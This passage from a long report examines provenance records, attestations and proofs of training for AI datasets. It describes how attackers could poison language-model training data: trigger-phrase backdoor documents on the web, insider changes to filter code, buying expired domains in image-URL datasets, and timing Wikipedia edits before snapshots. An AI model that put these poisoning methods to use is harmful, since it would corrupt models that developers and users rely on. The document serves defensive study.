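Changing the filter code is a better plan for the insider. She adds a rule that lets through any document containing a certain phrase, gets the change into the official repository, and waits for the next release. The platform runs the official code and records the commit accurately, so the provenance is true and the recipient's checks succeed. SLSA's Source track could help if the lab requires a second person to approve each change and the recipient checks for evidence of that approval. But SLSA offers no guarantee against a reviewer who is tricked or approves without reading,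 or against two trusted people who collude. Running the job again wouldn't help either, because the same code would let through the same documents. Someone would have to read the code, which is feasible for a few hundred lines.

In the fourth event, the thief has the employee's login, so Sigstore will issue him a certificate in her name. He can sign a doctored manifest and a matching bill. He can't sign provenance, because the platform keeps its key separately, and the genuine provenance lists digests that don't match his files. A recipient who checks only the signature will accept the doctored release, while one who requires provenance will reject it. The lab can also find the thief's entry in Sigstore's public log if it watches for signatures it didn't make. Without a log, as transparency.dev explains, a thief who sends a bad release to only one target may never be noticed.

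This protection works only if the stolen account is separate from the platform. The TanStack attackers took a credential from inside the real build workflow, so they got valid provenance as well as valid signatures.

The lab in this scenario runs its own platform, so if it were malicious, it could sign any provenance it liked without stealing anything. Moving the job to an independent platform would stop the lab from fabricating the record of the process, but the lab could still plant documents among the raw shards and approve the manifest that lists them. SLSA says its controls can't directly prevent this kind of attack. It suggests finding another reason to trust a producer, such as an active community that inspects its work, or legal and reputational incentives to behave well.

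In the last event, nobody at the lab or the hub does anything wrong. In July, an attacker puts a document on a public website. It is 400 words of ordinary English, apart from a trigger phrase and the response the attacker wants. The crawler collects it in August, and the platform computes the digest of the raw shard that contains it. The filter keeps the document because it is long enough, in English and not a near-duplicate. The employee then signs the manifest, and the bill correctly describes the dataset as a crawl of public pages.

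Every claim in the release is true. The digests match because nobody has changed the document since collection. The provenance lists the right code and inputs, and the document was in those inputs. No claim covers what whoever wrote the document intended, so no check can fail. The attacker may not need many such documents. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) puts the number needed to mislead a large language model at fewer than 300 files.

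The lab has no practical way to establish a property claim that the dataset contains no poison, though someone could disprove it by finding a poisoned document. The lab could more defensibly claim that a named scanner, in a named version, examined the files with these digests and flagged nothing. The recipient would then know what work had been done and could repeat it later with a better scanner, but she wouldn't know that the data is safe.

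### Text nobody has read

SLSA lists three areas that it doesn't cover:

- **Code quality.** A SLSA level doesn't show whether the developers followed secure coding practices.
- **Trust in the producer.** SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders at an organization the user trusts, but it doesn't address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software.
- **Transitive trust.** An artifact's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies.

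All three gaps matter more for a crawled dataset. A flawless filtering job may still output bad text. The people who wrote the pages are producers too, and most of them are strangers to the lab, without the community scrutiny or legal incentives that SLSA suggests relying on. In software, users can address transitive trust by checking the provenance of each dependency in turn. For example, SLSA cites the JavaScript package event-stream. The person who controlled one of its dependencies published a malicious version without changing that dependency's source code. Checking the dependency's provenance would have shown that the published code didn't come from its source. A lab that tries the same with a poisoned web page can trace it back to the crawl, but will find no earlier record to check.

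One of SLSA's guiding principles is to trust code instead of individuals, because code is static and can be analyzed, while individuals make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes act maliciously. If a user can trace a program back to its source code, she doesn't have to trust everyone with permission to upload a package. The trace ends at the source code, which other people can read.

A stored web page is static too, but reviewing all of a large collection is impractical. English Web Text takes up 2.4 GB, or about 400 million words at roughly six bytes per word. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 13 years to read it. At the same rate, fifty terabytes would take about 280,000 years.

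A lab also learns less from reading its training text than a programmer learns from reading code. A programmer who finds a line that sends passwords to an unfamiliar server knows what it will do when the program runs. A web page's effect on a model depends on the training process and the rest of the data, and an odd sentence may be an attack, a joke or a bad translation. So even after tracing a document to its source, the lab still has to decide whether to trust the person who wrote it or the site that hosted it, and it usually knows little about either.

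The principle applies better to small datasets that people write deliberately, such as the contractors' questions and answers described earlier. A reviewer can read every entry, so signed records of who wrote and reviewed each one would be evidence about its content.

### What the records are good for

Provenance is worth checking even though an attacker can defeat every check by editing a website, because checking it stops an attacker from replacing a finished shard. An attacker who controls a website still has to get the crawler to collect the page, get it past the filter, and hope that it affects the model as intended. An attacker who can replace a finished shard chooses exactly what the model sees. The equivalent attack on software, which checking provenance also stops, is uploading a bad package directly. SLSA describes this as the easiest attack to carry out and says that if nothing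 stops it, attacks on the build hardly need separate consideration.

The records are also useful after a successful attack. There doesn't seem to be a public case of signed records helping investigators trace a poisoned dataset, so the closest tests come from software. The best one is the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, in which attackers published four malicious versions in two rounds. The project normally published through an automated GitHub workflow that produced attestations. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from PyPI, the registry that hosts the package, describes how investigators used the attestations.

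Sigstore's log and the package attestations showed that the first round had come through the project's real workflow, not from a stolen upload token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or enter during the build, and investigators later traced it to the build's cache. The second round had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. The attacker had uploaded those versions with an old, unrevoked token. Martin-Jones, writing for Google's open source security team in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, also credits the attestations with letting responders audit the attack while it was under way.

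The attestations helped investigators narrow their search in the first round of the attack, and their absence exposed the second, but they didn't protect people who installed the malicious versions. PyPI expected missing attestations to become a more effective warning once installation tools recorded what provenance a package should have.

An investigation of English Web Text could proceed in much the same way. Suppose a developer finds that her model produces a planted answer, and she identifies a suspicious document in her copy of the data:

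1. She hashes the shard that contains the document and compares the digest with the signed manifest. If they differ, someone changed the file after the release, perhaps at the hub or in her own storage.
2. If they match, she compares the shard with the platform's provenance. A difference means that someone changed it between the job and the signature, or signed a doctored release with a stolen account.
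3. If the provenance matches too, the lab looks for the document in the raw shards. If it isn't there, the filter code or the platform put it in.
4. If the document is there, the lab compares the raw shards with the digests recorded at the crawl. If those match, the document probably came from the web.

Without the records, the developer would have to consider all these possibilities at once, and the lab and the hub could each blame the other. The last two steps work only if the lab has kept the raw shards, and the whole procedure depends on the lab and its platform being honest.

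The TanStack attack shows why such records can't be relied on alone. The packages' provenance pointed to the correct workflow, which could have reassured people. The status of the workflow runs was a more useful clue. SLSA reports that both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, and that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026). A lab should similarly watch for datasets released from jobs that failed.

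Finding the suspicious document is a separate research problem, but access to the training data makes it much easier. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested methods for tracing a bad response back to the examples that caused it. The experiment poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples (5%) by adding the trigger "TY" to the start of the instruction and changing the sentiment of the response. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, the best method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients, the adjustments that each example causes during training, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

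That is a small dataset with a crude trigger, and the investigator already had a prompt that triggered it. The result may not carry over to pretraining on trillions of words. But *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) points out that methods that look for suspicious examples need the examples. It addresses the harder case of an auditor who has only the released model and doesn't know which task triggers the attack or what content the attacker planted. A digest can't recreate lost data, so a lab that wants to use these methods has to keep the snapshot itself. The digest then shows that the stored copy is the one in the records.

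*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that research on tracing poisoning in federated learning, in which several participants train a model together, typically assumes that someone stored gradient information during training. Developers of code-completion models don't keep this information, and the records in this scenario wouldn't include it either.

Once the lab confirms that a release contains poisoned data, other companies can search their bills of materials for that release's digest and retrain or withdraw the affected models. The records also need to link each model to the models built from it, because a developer may fine-tune an affected model without downloading English Web Text.

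In practice, few of these connections are on record. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) studied 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets because so little was known about the models' supply chains. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports over two million models on the hub and cites earlier research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. A search for affected models will therefore find those whose developers kept good records and miss many others. Even a positive result relies on the developer's claim about what went into training, and that claim is hard to prove.

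The records can also provide evidence against insiders. In the third event, the provenance identifies the exact commit that changed the filter, and the repository's history shows which account submitted it and which account approved it. To hide her part, the insider would have to corrupt several systems, including the one that issues signing certificates. The risk of being identified may deter an employee who has a job to lose. However, the records alone don't prove she made the change, because she can say that someone stole her account, and investigators would need login records or other evidence to rule that out. SLSA also allows contributors to use pseudonyms, so for an open project the records may identify only a username.

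Signed false claims are useful evidence too. *Attestream* (2026) describes a system in which a data provider keeps sending data only if the recipient registers the hash of a model trained on the previous batch. The system can't tell whether a hash belongs to a real model, so a recipient can register a fake one. But a recipient who does this has signed a specific false claim, and the provider can demand to see the model. Similarly, if a malicious dataset publisher signed false provenance, customers who later discovered the truth would have a document that the publisher couldn't easily disown.

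Finally, an auditor with the lab's code, raw shards and classifier can rerun the filtering job on another machine and compare the results with the published digests. If the lab added documents after the job and signed false provenance to hide them, the auditor's output won't match. A rerun is therefore one of the few checks that can catch a malicious publisher, though it won't detect documents the publisher planted in the raw shards. SLSA describes independent "rebuilders" who routinely do this for software. The poisoned cache in the TanStack attack would not have affected their copies.

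The lab would have to design its job to give the same result each time. Removing near-duplicates can give different results depending on which copy the program sees first, so a job spread over many machines needs a fixed rule for which copy to keep. The auditor's platform must also be independent enough of the lab's that the same attack wouldn't compromise both. A publisher that treats its raw data as a trade secret would have to show it to the auditor. It could reasonably refuse to make the data public and still agree to show it to a single auditor under contract.

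## Can it be proved which data a model was trained on?

An auditor can rerun the lab's filtering job and compare the output with the published digests. Rerunning a training job is much less practical. A large run costs too much to repeat, and the repeat usually gives slightly different weights because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The digests could therefore differ even if nobody cheated.

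Signatures on a dataset and a model don't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. If a developer says she trained her model on the September 3 release of English Web Text, whose digest is `91be...`, customers have only her word for it. She could have used an older release, or added ten thousand pirated novels without disclosing them.

Some customers only want to know that the model was trained on English Web Text. Others, who worry about poisoning or copyright, want to know that it was trained on nothing else, which is harder to show. Testing the finished model settles neither question. Researchers have tried to detect training records from a model's behavior, for example by looking for text that it predicts unusually well. But Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier research in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that such tests can't reliably confirm or refute that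 a particular record was used.

Better evidence has to come from the training run itself. Trusted hardware can monitor the run, the developer can prove cryptographically that the run's arithmetic is correct, or a verifier can examine a saved record of the run.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. The TEE's signed report contains a digest of the program, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key. If the program trains a model and hashes everything it reads and writes, the signed report links the dataset to the model. The customer then has to trust the manufacturer and the program, but not the developer.

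Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, applies this to a whole pipeline, from data processing through training and evaluation to deployment. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, assume that the cloud company running the jobs, the hub storing the files and the producers of the data and models may all be dishonest. Each stage goes roughly as follows:

1. Atlas's client software checks that the machine's hardware, firmware and software match their expected measurements.
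2. The client hashes every file that the stage takes in. A verification service checks each digest against an expected value, and checks the file's history.
3. The stage runs inside the TEE while the client records what happens. For data processing, this includes each change to the dataset. For training, it includes the settings and the changes to the weights.
4. The client hashes the outputs and signs a "transformation attestation" with a key generated in the TEE. This attestation contains the hash of the attestation for each input.

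The last step links the stages. The model's attestation contains the hash of the cleaned dataset's attestation, which contains the hashes of the raw shards' attestations. A customer can follow this chain back from the model as far as necessary without seeing any of the data.

All the attestations go into a transparency log. The log also holds the expected digests, which Spoczynski and colleagues call golden values, for both the artifacts and the machines' software. If an employee slips a fourth shard into the raw folder, it should fail at step 2, because the log has no golden value for it. But somebody decides which digests go into the log, and Atlas relies on the log's operator to keep them accurate. A customer also needs to know that the training program can't fetch extra data by a route the client doesn't watch. Someone has to read the program to check this, because the TEE only identifies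 it.

The Atlas prototype uses Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and a modified version of Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues connected it to Kubeflow, a common tool for running machine-learning pipelines. They fine-tuned BERT, a fairly small language model, and rerankers, which sort search results and were built on models with about two billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from writing the records, and caching cut verification time by up to half. These figures are preliminary and have no detailed breakdown.

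They also come from a much easier setting than training a large model. The rerankers ran on ordinary Xeon processors, whereas large models train on thousands of GPUs. Atlas protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but fuller coverage of the GPU itself depends on newer hardware, and coordinating TEEs across many machines is still future work.

Spoczynski and colleagues also leave out physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through things like timing or memory access patterns. This is reasonable if the developer rents machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help her cheat. It is much less reasonable if she owns the machines, because then the person the customer doesn't trust has physical access to the hardware.

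*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel SGX, which protects a single program. That program trains a model and signs the digests of the dataset, the model's architecture and the finished model together. It hashes each file while reading it into memory, so nobody can swap the file between the check and its use.

The enclave, as SGX's protected area is called, can establish that data with the digest `91be...` produced a certain model. It has no idea that `91be...` is English Web Text. Duddu and colleagues therefore let an outside party certify what a dataset is, and the lab's signature on its release could serve this purpose. The customer needs both statements, one from the lab about the dataset and one from the enclave about the training run. (Another enclave can tie a single answer to the model that gave it, which helps customers who never receive the weights.)

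Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on models with up to 14.7 million parameters and datasets of up to about 100 MB. They describe the overhead as negligible, but they compare Laminator with a program that already runs in an enclave, so their figure includes hashing and signing but excludes any overhead from the enclave itself.

Mithril Security's AICert relies on a TPM, a security chip that records which software a machine started with. AICert binds the training settings, the dataset's hashes and the resulting weights into one record. According to *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), AICert supports only fine-tuning inside a predefined software container and gives a coarse view of what happens during the run. The paper's comparison doesn't include AICert's cost.

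AIBoMGen uses no special hardware. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings to a platform, but can't run her own code there. The platform trains the model, hashes everything involved, and signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. The hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But the jobs were small enough for one consumer GPU, and hashing fifty terabytes would take far longer.

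This approach limits flexibility because the platform accepts only approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression in one framework, TensorFlow. It also requires the same trust as a SLSA Build Level 3 platform, since whoever runs it can sign anything. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. That might satisfy customers in one country, but a company would still have to send its training data to a platform it doesn't control.

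### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. It can be used for training because training is a long series of calculations. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and adjusts the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, Bₜ for the batch, L for the error and ηₜ for the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment. Real training programs use more elaborate versions of this rule. The developer turns the step into a set of equations and proves that she knows a batch and intermediate values that satisfy them.

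In VFT, a protocol by Akgül and colleagues, the developer first publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules, along with a commitment to the dataset. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree over the examples. After training, she publishes a hash of the finished model and a proof that some series of batches, all drawn from the committed dataset, turns the starting model into the finished one under the published rules. Each step's proof contains digests of the weights before and after, so she can't skip or insert a step. The system combines these proofs into a single proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds.

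This gives the customer the stronger of the two claims. If every change to the weights came from the committed dataset, nothing else can have influenced the model during training. The customer has to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it, not the developer, the cloud company or the chip manufacturer.

But the proof doesn't cover the data that the original model was trained on. VFT is for fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a general-purpose model with a comparatively small dataset. If someone had poisoned the crawled text used to train the general-purpose model, the proof would still be valid.

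The proof also doesn't connect directly to the lab's signature. VFT uses hash functions suited to proof systems instead of SHA-256, and each entry in its tree includes a source and license along with the text. Its root therefore won't match `91be...`, even if the developer used exactly the lab's records. Either the lab has to publish a second commitment in VFT's format, or someone with access to the data has to confirm that both hashes cover the same records.

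Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on a server with up to four large GPUs. The fine-tuned models predicted text 2% to 3% worse by the usual measure, because the proof system replaces some of the arithmetic with approximations. One pass over their 200,000 English examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps. Proving those steps one after another would take about 15 hours at 16.8 seconds each.

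That would be practical for many companies, but Akgül and colleagues never name the model they fine-tuned or give its size. Other results suggest that it was small or that their measurements aren't comparable. The table shows how far proofs of training have come, using figures from Duddu and colleagues, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*:

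| What the developer proves | Scale | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of a logistic regression, a very simple model | 262,144 records with 1,024 attributes each | 72 seconds per pass over the data, including training | Duddu and colleagues |
| Training computations of a neural network (zkDL) | 10 million parameters | Tens of seconds | *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* |
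| One training iteration of an image classifier (Kaizen) | The VGG-11 network | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step on one example (zkLoRA) | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments | Liao and colleagues |

LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small matrices added to them, accounts for much of the jump to billions of parameters in the last row. Proving still took over 13 minutes per example for the slowest model, which has 13 billion parameters. At that rate, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about 93 days of proving on the single GPU that Liao and colleagues used. Several machines could share the work, but the total computation would be the same.

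Each of VFT's reported steps handles 64 examples in about a seventh of the time that zkLoRA's fastest proof takes for one, not counting the time for zkLoRA's commitments. VFT's times are reported without a model size, so they are weak evidence about what is possible with large models. VFT also proves that the examples came from a particular published dataset, which zkLoRA's protocol doesn't check, although it does prove each calculation in a step.

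Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), one of whom co-wrote the zkLoRA paper, measured the system again in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. They proved a step for a 13-billion-parameter model on a text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 327 seconds, and estimated that proving a step takes roughly a thousand times as much work as running it. In the original paper, Liao and colleagues had reported verification in under four seconds, but Xia and colleagues found that it took 14% to 31% as long as proving, which would be at least about 46 seconds for the 327-second proof.

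Liang and colleagues (October 2026) say that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. In their system, zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of training because the proof doesn't cover training.

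An auditor could use zkLLMPoT, from one of the most recent papers on "proof of training" for large language models, to test whether a model predicts a suspect document unusually well. She could be sure that the score was correct, but would still have to guess from the model's behavior whether the document was in the training data. The method therefore does not help prove which data a developer used. There is still no cryptographic proof for pretraining at anything close to a realistic scale.

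### Checking a record of the run

A developer can also keep a transcript of the training run and show it to a verifier. The transcript contains the data in training order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Because the verifier sees the data, this method suits a regulator or contracted auditor better than the general public.

An early version, called proof-of-learning, appeared in 2021. The verifier picks a few intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and checks whether the result is close to the developer's. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer can try to construct false checkpoints that fall within it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 follow-up that shares an author with the original proposal, argues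 that the method is less secure than people assume.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a test that needs less computation because it doesn't require retraining. It relies on language models briefly memorizing the data they were just trained on. Suppose the developer claims in the transcript that the model was trained on a certain shard between checkpoints 7 and 8. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts that shard. If the claim is true, checkpoint 8 should do noticeably better than checkpoint 7, and the improvement should be larger than on text from other parts of the run. If the developer never used the shard, this extra improvement will be missing. The developer also has to commit to the run's random seed in advance, so that she can't search afterward for one that fits a false transcript.

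Their tests caught several kinds of cheating, such as leaving out some of the data a developer claims to have used, training on a substantial amount of undisclosed data, and joining checkpoints from two separate runs and presenting them as a single run. They also caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research. The experiments covered GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and published checkpoints of other language models with up to a billion parameters.

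However, the method can't detect small additions to the training data, so it can't rule out a backdoor. An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant one, and a transcript that omitted those documents could still pass every test.

Later work makes training repeatable, which would expose even a small addition to the training data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that trains at higher precision than the final model needs and records how the program rounds borderline values. Another type of GPU can then reproduce the run exactly. The method worked for GPT-2 and for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters.

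If training can be repeated exactly, an auditor can retrain the model and compare the digests of her checkpoints with the developer's. If the digests differ, the two sides find the first checkpoint that doesn't match, and a referee repeats only the part of training just before it. This approach is called "optimistic" because everyone accepts the developer's result unless an auditor challenges it. *OVIG* (2026) is a more recent attempt at optimistic verification that uses gradients.

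Xia and colleagues point out that replication needs only one honest participant among those repeating the training. However, that participant must be able to afford the training, which is feasible for a 100-million-parameter model but probably not for one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The participant also needs all the training data, so nobody can act as auditor if the developer won't let anyone see it.

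### Proving a property of private data

Sometimes the verifier needs to know only a distributional property, meaning a statistic about the dataset as a whole, and not which records it contains. Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that at least 45% of the people in a bank's training data are women, but the bank can't hand over its customers' records. The bank then has to attest to the property without revealing the records.

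In Laminator, one enclave reads the records, calculates the ratio and signs it together with the dataset's digest. The enclave that trains the model signs the dataset's digest together with the model's. If the two dataset digests match, the regulator can conclude that the model was trained on data with the stated ratio, without seeing any customer's record. Duddu and colleagues tested this with race and sex in census records and photographs of faces.

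They had previously explored secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. But this would require the bank and the regulator to be online at the same time, and the bank would have to retrain the model for each new verifier. Any number of verifiers can use the same signed statement from an enclave.

Zero-knowledge proofs can do something similar. In VFT, the developer publishes a limit for each category of data, such as at most 5% medical examples in each pass. The proof shows that the batches stayed within the limits, and it can hide which examples the program picked. Hiding them added 6.4% to the proving time.

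ZkAudit, another proof system, is more general. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the committed data or weights, along with a proof that the result is correct. In principle, the novelist from the earlier example could request a search that ignores spacing and punctuation, which could find an altered copy of the short story that comparing digests would miss.

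These systems count labels that someone has to supply. Laminator's enclave counts the entries in the column marked "sex", and VFT counts the examples that someone tagged as medical. If a hospital record is tagged "general", it won't count toward the medical limit, but the proof will still be valid.

### Known data can still be poisoned

If a model could be reliably linked to the dataset it was trained on, investigators looking for affected models after an incident would no longer have to rely on what each developer chose to disclose. A developer who could prove she had trained only on the August release could also show that the September documents hadn't affected her model.

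None of these three approaches would have kept the poisoned page out of the dataset. If the attacker's web page from July is in the September 3 release, a developer who trains on that release can pass the checks of all three, because her model did learn from the lab's dataset. Atlas is meant to catch someone who changes data inside the pipeline, but a page poisoned before the crawl would get a golden value like any other. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in AIBoMGen. Their platform checks a dataset's structure, but poisoned or biased data in a valid format "will evade detection" because the platform doesn't examine the data's quality or the intent behind it.

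## Why do attestations break down for crawled web content?

A web page normally comes without a version number or a published digest, so a crawler has no signed release to check. Many pages also name no author, or name one nobody can identify. In the earlier example, an attacker put a page online in July and a crawler collected it in August, so the crawler is the first party that can attest to anything about the page.

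The same is true of nearly everything in a large text dataset. Common Crawl is a foundation that has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan. It holds 194.9 billion page captures, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). There is no official edition of the web to compare those captures with.

HTTPS lets a crawler verify which site a page came from, but not prove it to anyone else. In TLS, the protocol underneath HTTPS, the server signs part of the opening exchange to show that it holds the private key for its domain. The page itself is encrypted and authenticated with secret keys that the server and crawler share. Since the crawler has these keys too, it could have produced an equally convincing record of any page it liked. *WACZ Signing and Verification*, a specification for signed web archives by Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, describes this as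 a lack of "non-repudiation", meaning that the site can later deny having sent the page.

Even a signed copy from the server would identify only the site, and other people may have written some of the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found reader comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures suggests that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry planted comments into the dataset, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 documents.

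Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. The 3.4% counts pages that have comments, and the share where a stranger's comment would stay up is probably lower. But if a newspaper signed a page with comments, its signature would cover them as well as the article.

### Stable datasets and live sources

Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish versioned datasets, which suit signing, from continuously written data, which may not. The distinction matters even more for the web than for a company's own logs, because the lab doesn't know most of the people who write to the web.

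A Common Crawl release turns part of this live source into a stable dataset that Common Crawl or anyone else can sign.

Two popular kinds of dataset are only partly stable. One is a list of web addresses. The list never changes, but whoever controls an address can change what users download from it. The other is a periodic snapshot of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Each snapshot is fixed, but its contents depend on what each article said when it was captured. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes an attack on each kind.

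### Buying expired domains

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. Maintainers of such lists usually don't distribute the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user therefore downloads the images, perhaps years after the maintainers looked at them, and may receive different content. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

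The easiest way to carry out this attack is to buy a domain whose owner has let it expire. The buyer can then serve any picture to anyone who downloads the dataset later, while the caption stays the same. When Carlini and colleagues checked in 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M. Not all of those domains were for sale, but $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M.

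New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets. They returned an error message instead of a picture and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

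Carlini and colleagues also tested, on their own copy of LAION-400M, whether an attacker who can't change the captions could still do harm. For the label "apple", for example, they found 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) that were hosted on cheap domains and had captions mentioning apples. They replaced all of them with one unrelated picture so that a model trained on the data would label that picture an apple. The attack worked for six of ten target labels. A similar attack, meant to make an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as indecent, worked for nine of ten. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none, though they could examine only a sample of LAION-400M's domains.

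The maintainers can stop this attack by publishing a digest of each picture next to its address, so that the user's software can discard any download that doesn't match. Neither the photographer nor the website has to sign anything. But the digest has to cover the picture itself. LAION had released a version of its larger dataset with hashes of only the addresses and captions, which can't be used to detect a changed image. The maintainers also have to compute the digests before the attacker buys the domain, so downloading the pictures later and adding digests to an old list offers weaker protection.

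The problem with digests is that harmless changes break them too. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, and compared them with a fresh download in 2023:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original digest | 1.1 million |

The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized, cropped or re-encoded them. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the pictures that were still available, nearly all of them probably harmless. Checking perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them. COYO-700M includes such hashes. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches, so these hashes offer little protection against a deliberate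 attack.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. By the time they presented the paper at a security conference in 2024, six datasets had published SHA-256 digests of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION's five-billion-image collection. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

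Publishing digests didn't become standard practice, though. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, had none. LAION-400M's maintainers made theirs optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. The conference's reviewers correctly objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, but Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them.

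### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks dataset makers not to crawl its live site and publishes snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. Anyone can insert false text into an article, but volunteers often remove it within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will rarely appear in a snapshot.

An attacker can do much better than random. The snapshot job divides the articles among several workers, and each one goes through its share in order of ID number at a steady pace. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, publishes the starting time. If article i came up at a certain point in the previous snapshot, it will come up at about the same point in the next:

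tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is when the new snapshot starts, and the term in brackets is how long the previous job took to reach the article. If that was nine hours on June 1, the attacker would edit the article a little under nine hours into the next snapshot. A volunteer may undo the edit 20 minutes later, but the snapshot will keep it permanently.

Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. The researchers combined these predictions with records of how long volunteers had taken to undo past edits, about a third of which had lasted over an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They didn't edit any articles themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attack well below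 these rates, but an attacker with a particular message would need to poison only a few articles.

Neither digests nor signatures help against this attack, because the poison is already in the article when the snapshot job reads it.

Carlini and colleagues propose changing the timing of snapshots instead. If Wikimedia captured articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day. They estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, provided that the attacker couldn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Signed provenance could then record that the snapshot job included this waiting period, which would make the signature more informative.

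Neither defense works for the web as a whole. Conceptual Captions had an original set of pictures to hash, and Wikipedia has editors who remove vandalism, but Common Crawl has no trusted original and no editors. A page may also change completely between two visits for legitimate reasons, so a large change isn't suspicious in itself.

### Five possible repairs

Crawlers and websites could add evidence about where a page came from in several ways:

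| Repair | What it proves | Who has to take part | Present coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
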